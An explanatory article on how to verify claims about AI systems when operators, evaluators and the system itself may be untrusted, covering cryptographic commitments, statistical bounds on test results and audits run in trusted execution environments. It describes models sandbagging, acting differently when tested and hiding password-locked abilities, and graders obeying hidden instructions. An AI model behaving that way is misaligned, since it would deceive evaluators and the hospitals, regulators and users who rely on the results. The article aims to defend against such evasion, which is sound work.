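# Verifying claims about an AI system when the system, its operator and the evaluator may each be untrusted

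## The three parties and why none can simply be believed

Verifying a claim about an AI system means checking whether the claim is true without relying on the word of the people who built, ran or tested the system. The methods come from cryptography, computer hardware, statistics and auditing, and some of the thinking comes from arms control. They are needed because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the risks of the most capable AI systems but can see little of how companies build, evaluate and safeguard them.

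A developer might say that its language model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 100 requests of a stated kind, such as requests for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. As evidence, it might cite a test in which an outside organisation gave the model 300 prompts of that kind, kept their wording secret, and reported how many of the answers were dangerous. A hospital board choosing a supplier would then have to decide whether to believe the result.

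The developer's statement is a claim, meaning a statement about a named AI system that evidence could show to be false. The system is the AI model together with its prompts, tools and settings, so the same model with different standing instructions counts as a different system. The developer is the operator, the party that builds or runs the system and controls access to it. The outside organisation is the evaluator, which tests the system and reports the result. A single person or another AI model can also be the evaluator. The hospital board is a relying party, as is anyone else who acts on the claim, such as a regulator, an insurer or another state.

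This framing owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Many companies had by then adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company followed its own. The report proposed using "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. It listed ten mechanisms for supporting such claims. The institutional mechanisms were third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who find flaws, and sharing of incident reports. The software mechanisms were audit trails, research into how models work internally, and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware mechanisms were secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics who want to check industry's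 results. The report acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified. OpenAI said at the time that it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms. Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which directly connects the 2020 list to the auditing proposals of 2026.

### How each party can mislead

The operator has the most obvious motive to mislead, because a good result helps sell the product or satisfy a regulator, and it also has the best means. In most outside tests, the model stays on the operator's servers and the evaluator reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the operator can then in principle observe everything the evaluator does. A dishonest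 operator could record the 300 prompts and train the model to refuse them and little else. It could also give the evaluator a cautious version of the model and sell customers a more compliant one. Bucknall and colleagues see an ongoing incentive for such swaps, since the qualities that make a model sell can conflict with those that make it score well in an audit.

They compare the operator with Volkswagen. Some of its cars carried software that used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect emissions tests, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI operator could cheat more easily because it usually knows when the tests take place and keeps control of the system throughout, so it doesn't need to detect them. It may also have a say in which results are published.

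Operators also mislead by accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside evaluators and before releasing it. A developer might fix a bug or rewrite the system prompt but leave the old test result on its website. It might also train a model on a large share of the internet's text without realizing that the text includes the test questions.

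An evaluator may depend on the operator for its fee and nearly always depends on it for access. Bucknall and colleagues write that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, and that an operator that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without consequence. An evaluator that hopes to work with the operator again therefore has some reason to be lenient. It could easily cheat by choosing mild prompts, grading generously or inventing a result. If the prompts are private, nobody else can check the results. An evaluator can also misuse its tests to harm the operator. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues imagine a state that uses secret test questions to learn whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the rival's military.

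A weak test is probably the more common problem. If all 300 prompts ask for dangerous help outright, the model may refuse every one but still comply when a user rephrases the request five times. In 2023 Anthropic staff described an audit of one of their models by ARC, an evaluator now called METR. After reading the final report, they realised they could have helped ARC find more of the concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues treat the episode as an argument against keeping an evaluator's methods from the operator, but reply that operators could instead give evaluators more access and information. They add that an evaluator's independence may be worth having it rediscover some of what the operator already knew.

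The word "motive" fits the system itself less well. Still, a model can learn in training to behave differently in a test than in use, whether or not the operator intended it. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) is one form of this. Ordinary training can also produce a false result without anything like intent. Suppose an automatic grader marks as safe any answer that opens with a refusal. A model that politely refuses and then gives the harmful instructions anyway will score as safe 300 times out of 300. If the developer used the same grader during training, then training rewarded that pattern without anyone planning it.

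### "Untrusted" as a design assumption

In this field, a party is "untrusted" when the conclusion of a check must not depend on that party's honesty or competence. A designer can treat people as untrusted even if she thinks they are decent, just as a grocer's scale can be certified without anyone suspecting the grocer of cheating.

Harack and colleagues, who write about treaties between states, design against a covert adversary, the cryptographers' term for an actor that follows the rules only when it might get caught breaking them. They also make pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, because a scheme that works in the hard case will probably work in easier ones.

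Honest operators arguably gain most from the assumption that no party can simply be believed. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, observe that users must take a developer's results for a closed model at face value, because repeating the test on the model's outputs is costly or impossible. The hospital board therefore cannot tell an honest operator's figure from an invented one. The assumption also covers carelessness without extra checks, because a check that detects a swapped model works whether the swap was fraud or a tired engineer's mistake. Verification does require equipment and staff time and cause delay, so for a low-stakes claim a relying party may sensibly decide to take the operator's word.

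### Soundness, completeness and confidentiality

Cryptographers model this kind of situation as a prover trying to convince a verifier of a statement, where the verifier accepts only what it can check. For example, Anna has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she is right every time. If they do not, she can only guess, and her chance of being right in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, though he still does not know which one is red.

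The game has the properties that a test of an AI system needs. Soundness means that a false claim rarely passes, whatever the untrusted parties do. Completeness means that a true claim usually passes when the parties are honest. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined both mathematically in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). For a statement *n* bits long, they asked for a proof that convinces the verifier with probability of, say, 1/2ⁿ if the statement is false and 1 − 1/2ⁿ if it is true. Confidentiality means that the parties keep their secrets during the test. Its strictest version is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier nothing except that the assertion is true (Vadhan, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, 2007).

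Suppose the parties agree that the claim passes only if none of the answers to the 300 prompts gives dangerous help. A model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100 then passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent, and one whose true rate is 2 in 100 passes with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, about 0.2 percent, so the test has decent soundness. Its completeness is worse, because a model that gives dangerous help once in 1,000 requests, for which the claim is true by a wide margin, passes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, about 74 percent, and fails the rest of the time by chance. Allowing one or two dangerous answers would let more good models pass, but also more bad ones.

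These figures account only for luck. They hold if the prompts are a fair sample of the stated kind, if the named model answered them and had not been exposed to them before, and if the evaluator graded correctly and reported truthfully. A model that helps with one dangerous request in three can pass with near certainty once its operator has trained it on the 300 prompts. So the 5 percent is not yet soundness as defined above, which has to hold whatever the operator and the evaluator do, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in closing that gap.

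The AI case also differs from the textbook model, which lets the prover cheat in any way but assumes that the verifier is honest. Here the evaluator is the verifier when it checks the operator's claims, and the prover when it reports to the hospital board. The board is the party that needs to be convinced, but it never saw the test and has the least evidence to go on.

### Weights against questions

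The operator and the evaluator have conflicting interests in confidentiality. The operator wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine what the model does, because anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite training costs in the tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced commercial models, and add that concerns about misuse and national security are now further reasons for secrecy. The evaluator wants to protect its questions, because an operator that has seen them could train the model to behave safely on those tasks only, or to hide its true ability on them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns. Questions for a security test may also contain dangerous material.

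Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when either the model's owner or the evaluator needs information that the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem when both do. In the example, the evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model answered, and the operator may regard details of the version as a trade secret. The operator wants assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and does not try to extract the model. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator's requests, which means reading the 300 prompts.

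Usually the evaluator concedes and sends its prompts to the operator's servers. Some operators offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no copy, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. Because of the risk that the operator would keep the prompts, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets, but then everyone would have to trust another party. The method of South and colleagues, which attaches a mathematical proof to a test result, keeps the weights private but works on public questions, so it doesn't help an evaluator keep its questions secret.

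Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing from inside Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the same choice, in which either the evaluator hands over its prompts or the company hands over its weights. In August 2026 they announced a test inside protected hardware in which neither side did so. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and every earlier AI evaluation had left one side bearing the risk. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software and so has an interest in describing the test this way, but its general point agrees with what Bucknall and colleagues found a year earlier.

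Hiding the questions from the operator also hides them from the hospital board, and a lazy or dishonest evaluator benefits from secrecy as much as a careful one. Some people argue for publishing evaluations so that anyone can judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find that argument compelling, and suggest that a separate body could accredit evaluators, or that openness could vary with the sensitivity of the test.

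### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Nearly every scheme for verifying claims about AI uses a few cryptographic tools that ease this tension. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to construct a second file with the same string.

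A commitment is a published hash that fixes a file's content without revealing it. Before the test, the evaluator publishes a hash of its 300 prompts and the operator publishes a hash of the weights. If the evaluator later presents different prompts as the originals, their hash will not match the published one. If a file contains only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and compare the results with the published hash. To prevent such guessing, the party making the commitment adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and later reveals the string with the rest of the content.

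Harack and colleagues explain that a party can also commit to many pieces of data and let the verifier choose a few for it to reveal. Suppose the evaluator commits to each of the 300 prompts separately. After the test, the hospital board, or an expert acting for it, picks ten at random and asks to see them. If the evaluator had padded the set with 60 harmless questions, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The other 290 prompts stay secret, so the evaluator has to replace only the ten it showed.

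A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the document's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that this signer signed exactly this text. In the example, the evaluator might sign the statement that the model with this hash, given the prompts with that hash, produced no dangerous answers in 300. The signature prevents the operator from altering the number and the evaluator from denying having reported it.

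The sentence can still be false. A signature shows who made a statement and a hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but neither shows whether the prompts were a good test or which weights produced the answers. The operator can publish a correct hash of the model it named, and the evaluator can sign an honest report of what it saw, even if a different model answered the 300 prompts.

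## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

The parties have to agree on what a claim means before anyone can test it or sign a result. Suppose a developer announces that "our model is safe for biology questions". No result could contradict this, because the developer has not said which version of the model, which questions, or what would count as unsafe. The claim might mean that the model refuses to help people make weapons, or that it answers students' questions about cells correctly, and a model could do one but not the other.

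A version that evidence could refute might look like this:

> As of 1 October 2026, model M 4.2 (the weights with the published hash), running with system prompt 12, no web access and the default settings, gives usable help in response to fewer than 1 in 100 single-message English requests for help growing, altering or spreading a pathogen on list L. Grading guide G defines "usable help". The evidence is a test on 300 requests drawn at random from collection C. A model that gave usable help in response to 1 in 100 or more of such requests would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time. The claim expires on 1 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, the system prompt, the tools or the settings.

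No marketing department would print this, but leaving out any part of it causes a particular problem.

| Part of the claim | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | The developer can answer any bad result by saying that it concerned a different version |
| Property | The developer and the evaluator can disagree about whether half a recipe counts as dangerous help |
| Conditions | Readers assume that a test in polite English also covers users who write in Thai or argue for an hour |
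| Threshold | One dangerous answer in 10 and one in 10,000 can both pass as "safe" |
| Permitted error | Nobody knows how easily a bad model could have passed by luck |
| Date | Nobody can match the claim to the model's history of changes |
| What ends its validity | The result stays on the website after the system has changed |

The version matters even when a change looks trivial. Companies often compress a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run, and then announce that it performs as well as before. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same overall score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An equal score is therefore weak evidence that a safety result for the original also holds for the compressed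 model.

The grading rule is part of the property being claimed. Singh also changed the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text on a set of maths problems, and the model's score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent with exactly the same output. This was one model on one task, but a safety grader that searches answers for certain phrases could have the same weakness.

A claim's conditions should include how many tries a user gets. If a model gives dangerous help once in 200 requests and the tries are independent, a user who tries 100 times has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of getting it at least once. Companies count tries differently, so zero successes can mean different things in different reports. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an OpenAI result came from many attempts at a single task,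 while Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. According to the same paper, a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures. For example, one dangerous answer in 300 is 0.33 percent, which a company could round to 0%.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A developer might support the biology claim with a high score on a multiple-choice exam about laboratory safety. The exam tests whether the system knows the safety rules, so even a genuine high score wouldn't establish that it refuses to help someone break them.

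A precise claim can also mislead. The biology claim covers only single messages in English, and a determined misuser would probably send more than one. A model that refused every biology question would satisfy the claim, so a school that wants to use the model needs a second claim about how often it answers legitimate questions. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical methods for verifying AI rest on unexamined assumptions about how to turn a complicated social problem into a computation, and that dishonest developers can exploit these assumptions. This is a good reason for the relying party, or an expert acting for it, to have a say in the wording. It is hardly a reason to return to vague claims, which are even easier to exploit.

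### How checkable published claims are

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. On a six-field rubric for reproducibility, only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully specified the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat the test.

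Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. He designed the rubric for it, and a stricter or looser rubric would give a different figure. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, 13 successes would be consistent with a true share of about 13 to 33 percent. The claims that failed may still be true, and an auditor with private access might be able to check some of them.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what its makers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards, the information sheets that developers post with their models on the website Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a public benchmarking project at Stanford. Using a three-point scale that followed principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, Mahule found 38.1 percent of the claims well supported, 20.1 percent unsubstantiated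 and the other 41.8 percent in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated.

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 percent around the main figure. The textbook formula for 412 unrelated claims gives almost the same interval, which suggests that Mahule did not account for similarities between claims in the same document. The interval also doesn't account for how differently another reader might have graded the claims, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

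The 21 and 38 percent measure different things, since a developer can have good evidence for a claim that outsiders can't reproduce. Singh's audit, which followed a plan fixed in advance, came closest to checking for the parts in the table above. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, none stated beforehand how small a difference would count as a match, and none came with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks. Five gave too little information for Singh to assess them numerically. Like Chaudhury, Singh judged only whether the evidence was sufficient and did not call any claim false.

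*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also found that safety was poorly documented. It used language models to score how complete the documentation of 50 models was. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, and most other providers scored below 60. The largest gaps were in deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and child safety. Completeness scores from an AI grader are weak evidence by themselves, but the pattern fits Mahule's findings.

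Longer documents don't necessarily make claims easier to check. Anthropic publishes detailed system cards, which are technical reports on how it built and tested a model. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reports in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

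### "Can", "cannot" and "never did"

A developer that claims its model can find a flaw in a piece of hospital software only has to show it doing so once. Harack and colleagues compare this to a state proving that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. One success does not show how often the model succeeds, and the audience still needs evidence that the named system produced it. South and colleagues list, among possible deceptions, a company claiming a perfect score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for a model that does not exist.

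Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because a better prompt might succeed where earlier ones failed. Users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release, so Harack and colleagues treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. They also describe an operator deliberately training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, in which case an evaluator without the password could test for a year and not find the ability.

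A claim that a developer never did something covers its whole history. A developer that says it never trained on the evaluator's prompts, for example, would have to account for every training run, including any it has not mentioned. Harack and colleagues recommend starting with what a party has declared, which inspectors can check, and searching separately for what it left out. They add that inspectors can use the fact that computing power is finite. If a developer owns 1,000 AI chips and accounts for 98 percent of their working hours, any secret training must have used the other 2 percent, unless the developer has chips that inspectors don't know about.

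For most claims about how a model behaves, the practical solution is to replace "cannot" or "never" with a rate and to state how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the behavior. A sample of answers can then support the claim.

### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose the evaluator reports no dangerous answers to its 300 prompts about breaking into a hospital's network. Let *p* be the share of all such requests to which the model gives dangerous help. The chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5 percent when

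*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

The 95 percent upper limit is therefore 0.994 percent, just under the 1 in 100 that the developer claimed. A model with a rate above that limit would have produced a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. This does not mean the claim has a 95 percent probability of being true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

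Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, which is known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the number of clean answers needed for a limit of 1 in 100 at 299, and for 1 in 1,000 at about 3,000. Seven of the eight test suites it reviews are large enough for a limit of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. A clean result on the largest, with 2,100 prompts, gives a limit of 0.14 percent. A limit of just under 1 percent may be too high for a busy system. If people sent the model 10,000 requests of this kind in a year, 99 dangerous answers would be compatible with a clean result on 299 trials.

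One dangerous answer in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. With one failure, the evaluator would have needed 473 prompts to keep the limit below 1 percent. A developer that rounds one failure down to "0%" therefore hides that its test no longer supports its claim.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. Suppose the evaluator wrote only blunt requests, but a fifth of real requests are disguised, for example as a story about a fictional hacker. The limit then applies only to the blunt requests. The model could help with every disguised request, which would make its overall rate at least 20 percent.

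The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might write 30 requests and have a program reword each ten times. If the model treats all ten versions alike, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), about 9.5 percent.

The system must also behave in use as it did in the test. If it can recognise a test, the bound applies only to its behaviour under test, however many prompts the evaluator adds. Grading errors also weaken the result. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the true rate could be just under 2 percent.

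### How a false claim could pass

Carelessness or a party that wants the claim to pass can break any of these assumptions. The table below lists ways the hospital claim could pass even if it were false. "Collusion" with the system means only that its behaviour fits the other party's deception, usually because someone trained it that way.

| Party or pair | How the false claim could pass | What might expose it |
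|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves a more cautious model during the test, trains on prompts it recorded earlier, or publishes only the best of several tests | Evidence of which weights answered; fresh prompts; a public register of tests |
| Evaluator | Picks mild prompts, grades generously or invents the result | An outside expert who inspects a random sample of prompts and answers |
| System | Answers more cautiously when a prompt resembles a test | A comparison with its behaviour in ordinary use |
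| Operator and evaluator | The evaluator hands over the prompts in advance, or the two agree on a result | Prompts and graders that neither of them chose |
| Operator and system | The operator trains the model to help attackers only when a prompt contains a password | Inspection of the training data and code; attempts to draw out hidden abilities |
| Evaluator and system | An AI grader overlooks dangerous answers in a style it shares with the tested model, or obeys an instruction hidden in an answer | People who grade a random sample again |

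An operator can mislead effectively by publishing only its best result. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 100 is unlikely to pass any one test, but if the operator commissions 20 tests with fresh prompts, the chance that the model passes at least one is about 63 percent, and everything the operator publishes about that test can be true. Swapping the model need not involve much malice either. South and colleagues note that a usually trustworthy company might run a smaller model to save money.

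Collusion between the operator and the evaluator is especially hard to catch, because normally each can check the other to some extent. Adding a second check helps if the two are independent. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20 percent chance of getting past one check and a 5 percent chance of getting past another, so a 1 percent chance of getting past both. Two evaluators who depend on the same operator for their fees are not independent, so the chance of getting past both could be close to 5 percent.

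*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a way for a group of auditors to test whether a language model treats two groups of people differently when some of the auditors secretly work with the company they are auditing. Each auditor signs its reports so that the others cannot alter them. Auditors also need approval before joining, which prevents a cheat from entering under many names. The method assumes that the corrupt auditors do not coordinate. This seems optimistic, because a company that had corrupted two auditors could coordinate them itself.

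### Requirements for a sound setup

Working backwards from the table, the hospital board could ask for the following:

1. The parties fix the wording of the claim, the grading guide, the number of prompts and the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.
2. The operator commits to the complete system, including its settings and tools, before it could have learned the prompts.
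3. A random procedure that neither the operator nor the evaluator controls selects the prompts from a collection that represents the requests in the claim.
4. The board receives evidence that the committed system, and no other, produced the answers.
5. Someone other than the evaluator grades a random sample of the answers again.
6. The parties register each test before it begins and publish the result, even if the system fails or they abandon the test.
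7. Someone compares the system's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use, and looks for abilities that it may be hiding.
8. At least one of the people doing the checking depends on neither the operator nor the evaluator for money or access.
9. The developer states what would end the claim's validity, and someone watches for it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding.

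The sixth requirement does not forbid a second attempt, which an honest developer will want if its model fails by bad luck. The parties can agree beforehand on two attempts and make each one harder to pass. If the evaluator uses 368 prompts each time, a model with a rate of 1 in 100 has at most a 5 percent chance of producing a clean result in at least one of the two attempts.

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Keeping the test prompts secret stops the operator from coaching the model, but it can also hide flaws in the test. Showing the prompts to more reviewers would expose those flaws, but any reviewer might leak them. If five reviewers each have an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the prompts, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent.

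Protecting the operator's secrets can expose the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues found that many proposals for private or verifiable evaluation focus on the model owner's privacy. One of them lets outsiders run many kinds of audit on a private model, but requires the owner to view and approve all the audit code. This makes it harder for an evaluator to steal the weights, but it also shows the owner how the audit works before it runs. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes keeping benchmarks private so that models cannot train on them. Its arrangements differ depending on whether the parties trust the model's owner, the owner of the test data or an outsider, and it treats how to audit a hidden benchmark as a separate problem.

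Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise in which engineers build the testing infrastructure in the open, where anyone can look for flaws, and only some of the test content stays secret. Outsiders can then check how the test runs, though they still have to trust someone about the secret content.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to avoid long-lived secrets. A program generates the test prompts from a public random number, such as a lottery result, that is revealed only after the parties have fixed the model and the criteria. The evaluator can't pick mild prompts, the operator can't learn the exact prompts in advance, and anyone can regenerate and inspect them afterwards. The operator can still study the program and train the model on thousands of its outputs. If the model then behaves safely on every prompt the program can produce, the claim is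 true of those prompts, but whether it is also true of real requests depends on how well the program's author understood the people who attack hospitals.

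## Running the test in protected hardware

The hospital board wants evidence that all 300 prompts were answered by the model the developer committed to. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's owner, can help provide that evidence. The shielding applies to both parties' files, so the developer can load the weights and the evaluator can load the prompts into the same machine without either seeing the other's file.

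### Isolation and remote attestation

Whoever runs a computer in a data centre can normally read everything on it. The hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers, can copy any customer's memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system cannot access, and detects tampering with that memory. Early TEEs could hold only a small program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which can hold a language model.

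Shielding alone wouldn't help the board, because a developer could say that it had run a protected test and have done nothing of the kind. The chip also has to show what it loaded. This is called remote attestation, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gives a clear account of it:

1. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the software and data it loads and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
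2. An expert acting for the board sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that belongs to that chip.
4. The expert checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with the chip's maker, which vouches that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
5. The expert checks that the random number is the one she sent, and compares the measurement with a published list of approved values.

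If the expert didn't check the certificates, the developer could sign the report with a key it had generated on a laptop. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old report after changing the software. The list of approved values is just as important, because a valid signature on an unfamiliar measurement shows only that some program ran on a genuine chip. To draw up the list, someone has to read the test program's source code, build the program and hash the result.

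Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a machine with an Intel main processor and Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs start in a protected mode, encrypt the data they exchange with the main processor and with each other, and supply their own attestation report. The expert then has two reports to check, one rooted in Intel's keys and one in Nvidia's.

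### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines these ingredients into a complete procedure for testing a model. The procedure is designed for cases where the operator and the evaluator don't trust each other, and the machine may belong to a third company that neither trusts. The evaluator and a regulator first agree on the test program and data.

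If the operator's model is too large to test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the operator can have a TEE compress it and sign a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. This stops the operator from submitting an unrelated, better-behaved small model and calling it a compressed version of its product. It doesn't show that the compressed model behaves like the full one, and Singh's comparisons of compressed models with their originals give good reason to doubt that it always does.

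A fresh TEE starts from publicly available software and generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and attests to the public one, which proves that the key came from a TEE running the approved software. The operator checks this attestation, encrypts its weights so that only this TEE can read them, and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with its prompts and test program. This way, the evaluator can't copy the weights, the operator can't train on the prompts, and the machine's owner sees only encrypted data.

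The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which a program cannot interfere with the rest of the TEE, because the model file and the test program both come from untrusted parties. The operator could hide code in the model file that tries to change the score, and the evaluator could write a test program that tries to smuggle out the weights. The test also releases only one overall result, which limits how much of the weights that result could leak. A count of dangerous answers between 0 and 300 can carry at most about 8 bits of information, while a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up about 32 billion bits.

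**Publishing the result.** The trusted execution environment (TEE) signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. It then adds the statement to a public log. Neither the operator nor the evaluator can later change the score or attach it to another model.

The main text describes a signature that covers the score, but in the published pseudocode the signing function receives only the hashes, and the TEE publishes the score separately. This is presumably a mistake in the pseudocode. If a programmer copied it, anyone could change the score without invalidating the signature.

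The protocol also has a gap at this step if the operator runs the machine, because Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication. The operator could cut the connection after each bad score and run the test again. Language models answer partly at random, so a later attempt might pass. The board could notice the missing runs only with the register of tests from its list of requirements.

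A customer later talks to the model in another TEE, which downloads the earlier attestations, hashes the model that the operator loads, and shuts down if the hash differs from the one on record. With each reply, the customer receives a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the test score. This is called attested inference (inference means running a trained model). It prevents the operator from secretly serving a cheaper model, and it gives a customer who receives a dangerous answer proof of which model produced it.

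At this last step, the protocol checks only the model's hash. To support the whole hospital claim, an operator would also have to include the system prompt, tools and settings in the measured software.

### The Cambridge prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built the protocol on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, in 4-bit compressed form on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (documents to summarise) and ToxicChat (real user messages, some meant to provoke offensive replies). For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a rented GPU.

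| Set-up | MMLU accuracy | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 48.6% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10 percent. It roughly doubled the cost because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine, part of which the enclave couldn't use. Most of the difference from the last row comes from not using a GPU.

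The compressed model's three accuracy scores could differ by chance, since a score on 500 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. The GPU score is probably higher because the model was uncompressed there and had a different limit on how much text it could take in at once. On ToxicChat, the model gave toxic answers 2.4 percent of the time in the enclave and 2.6 percent on the GPU. A relying party who saw only the enclave's MMLU score would have underestimated the full model by 7.5 points, a serious error when testing for dangerous capabilities.

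In Schnabl and colleagues' table, the enclave run costs $5.80 and GPU inference costs $0.12, a ratio of about 48. They report a ratio of 21.7, which matches the $2.61 cost of the four-core run without an enclave divided by the GPU's cost.

The absolute cost is small. If the model answered each of the evaluator's 300 prompts with 200 tokens, the run would take about nine hours and cost about $3.50 in the enclave, compared with five minutes and 7 cents on the GPU. Memory was the harder limit, because the enclave could not comfortably hold even this small model uncompressed. Schnabl and colleagues expected that running the test on protected GPUs would remove this limit for models that fit on one GPU, and guessed that the overhead could fall to about five times.

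### Overheads on protected GPUs

Measurements from 2026 suggest that their guess was too pessimistic.

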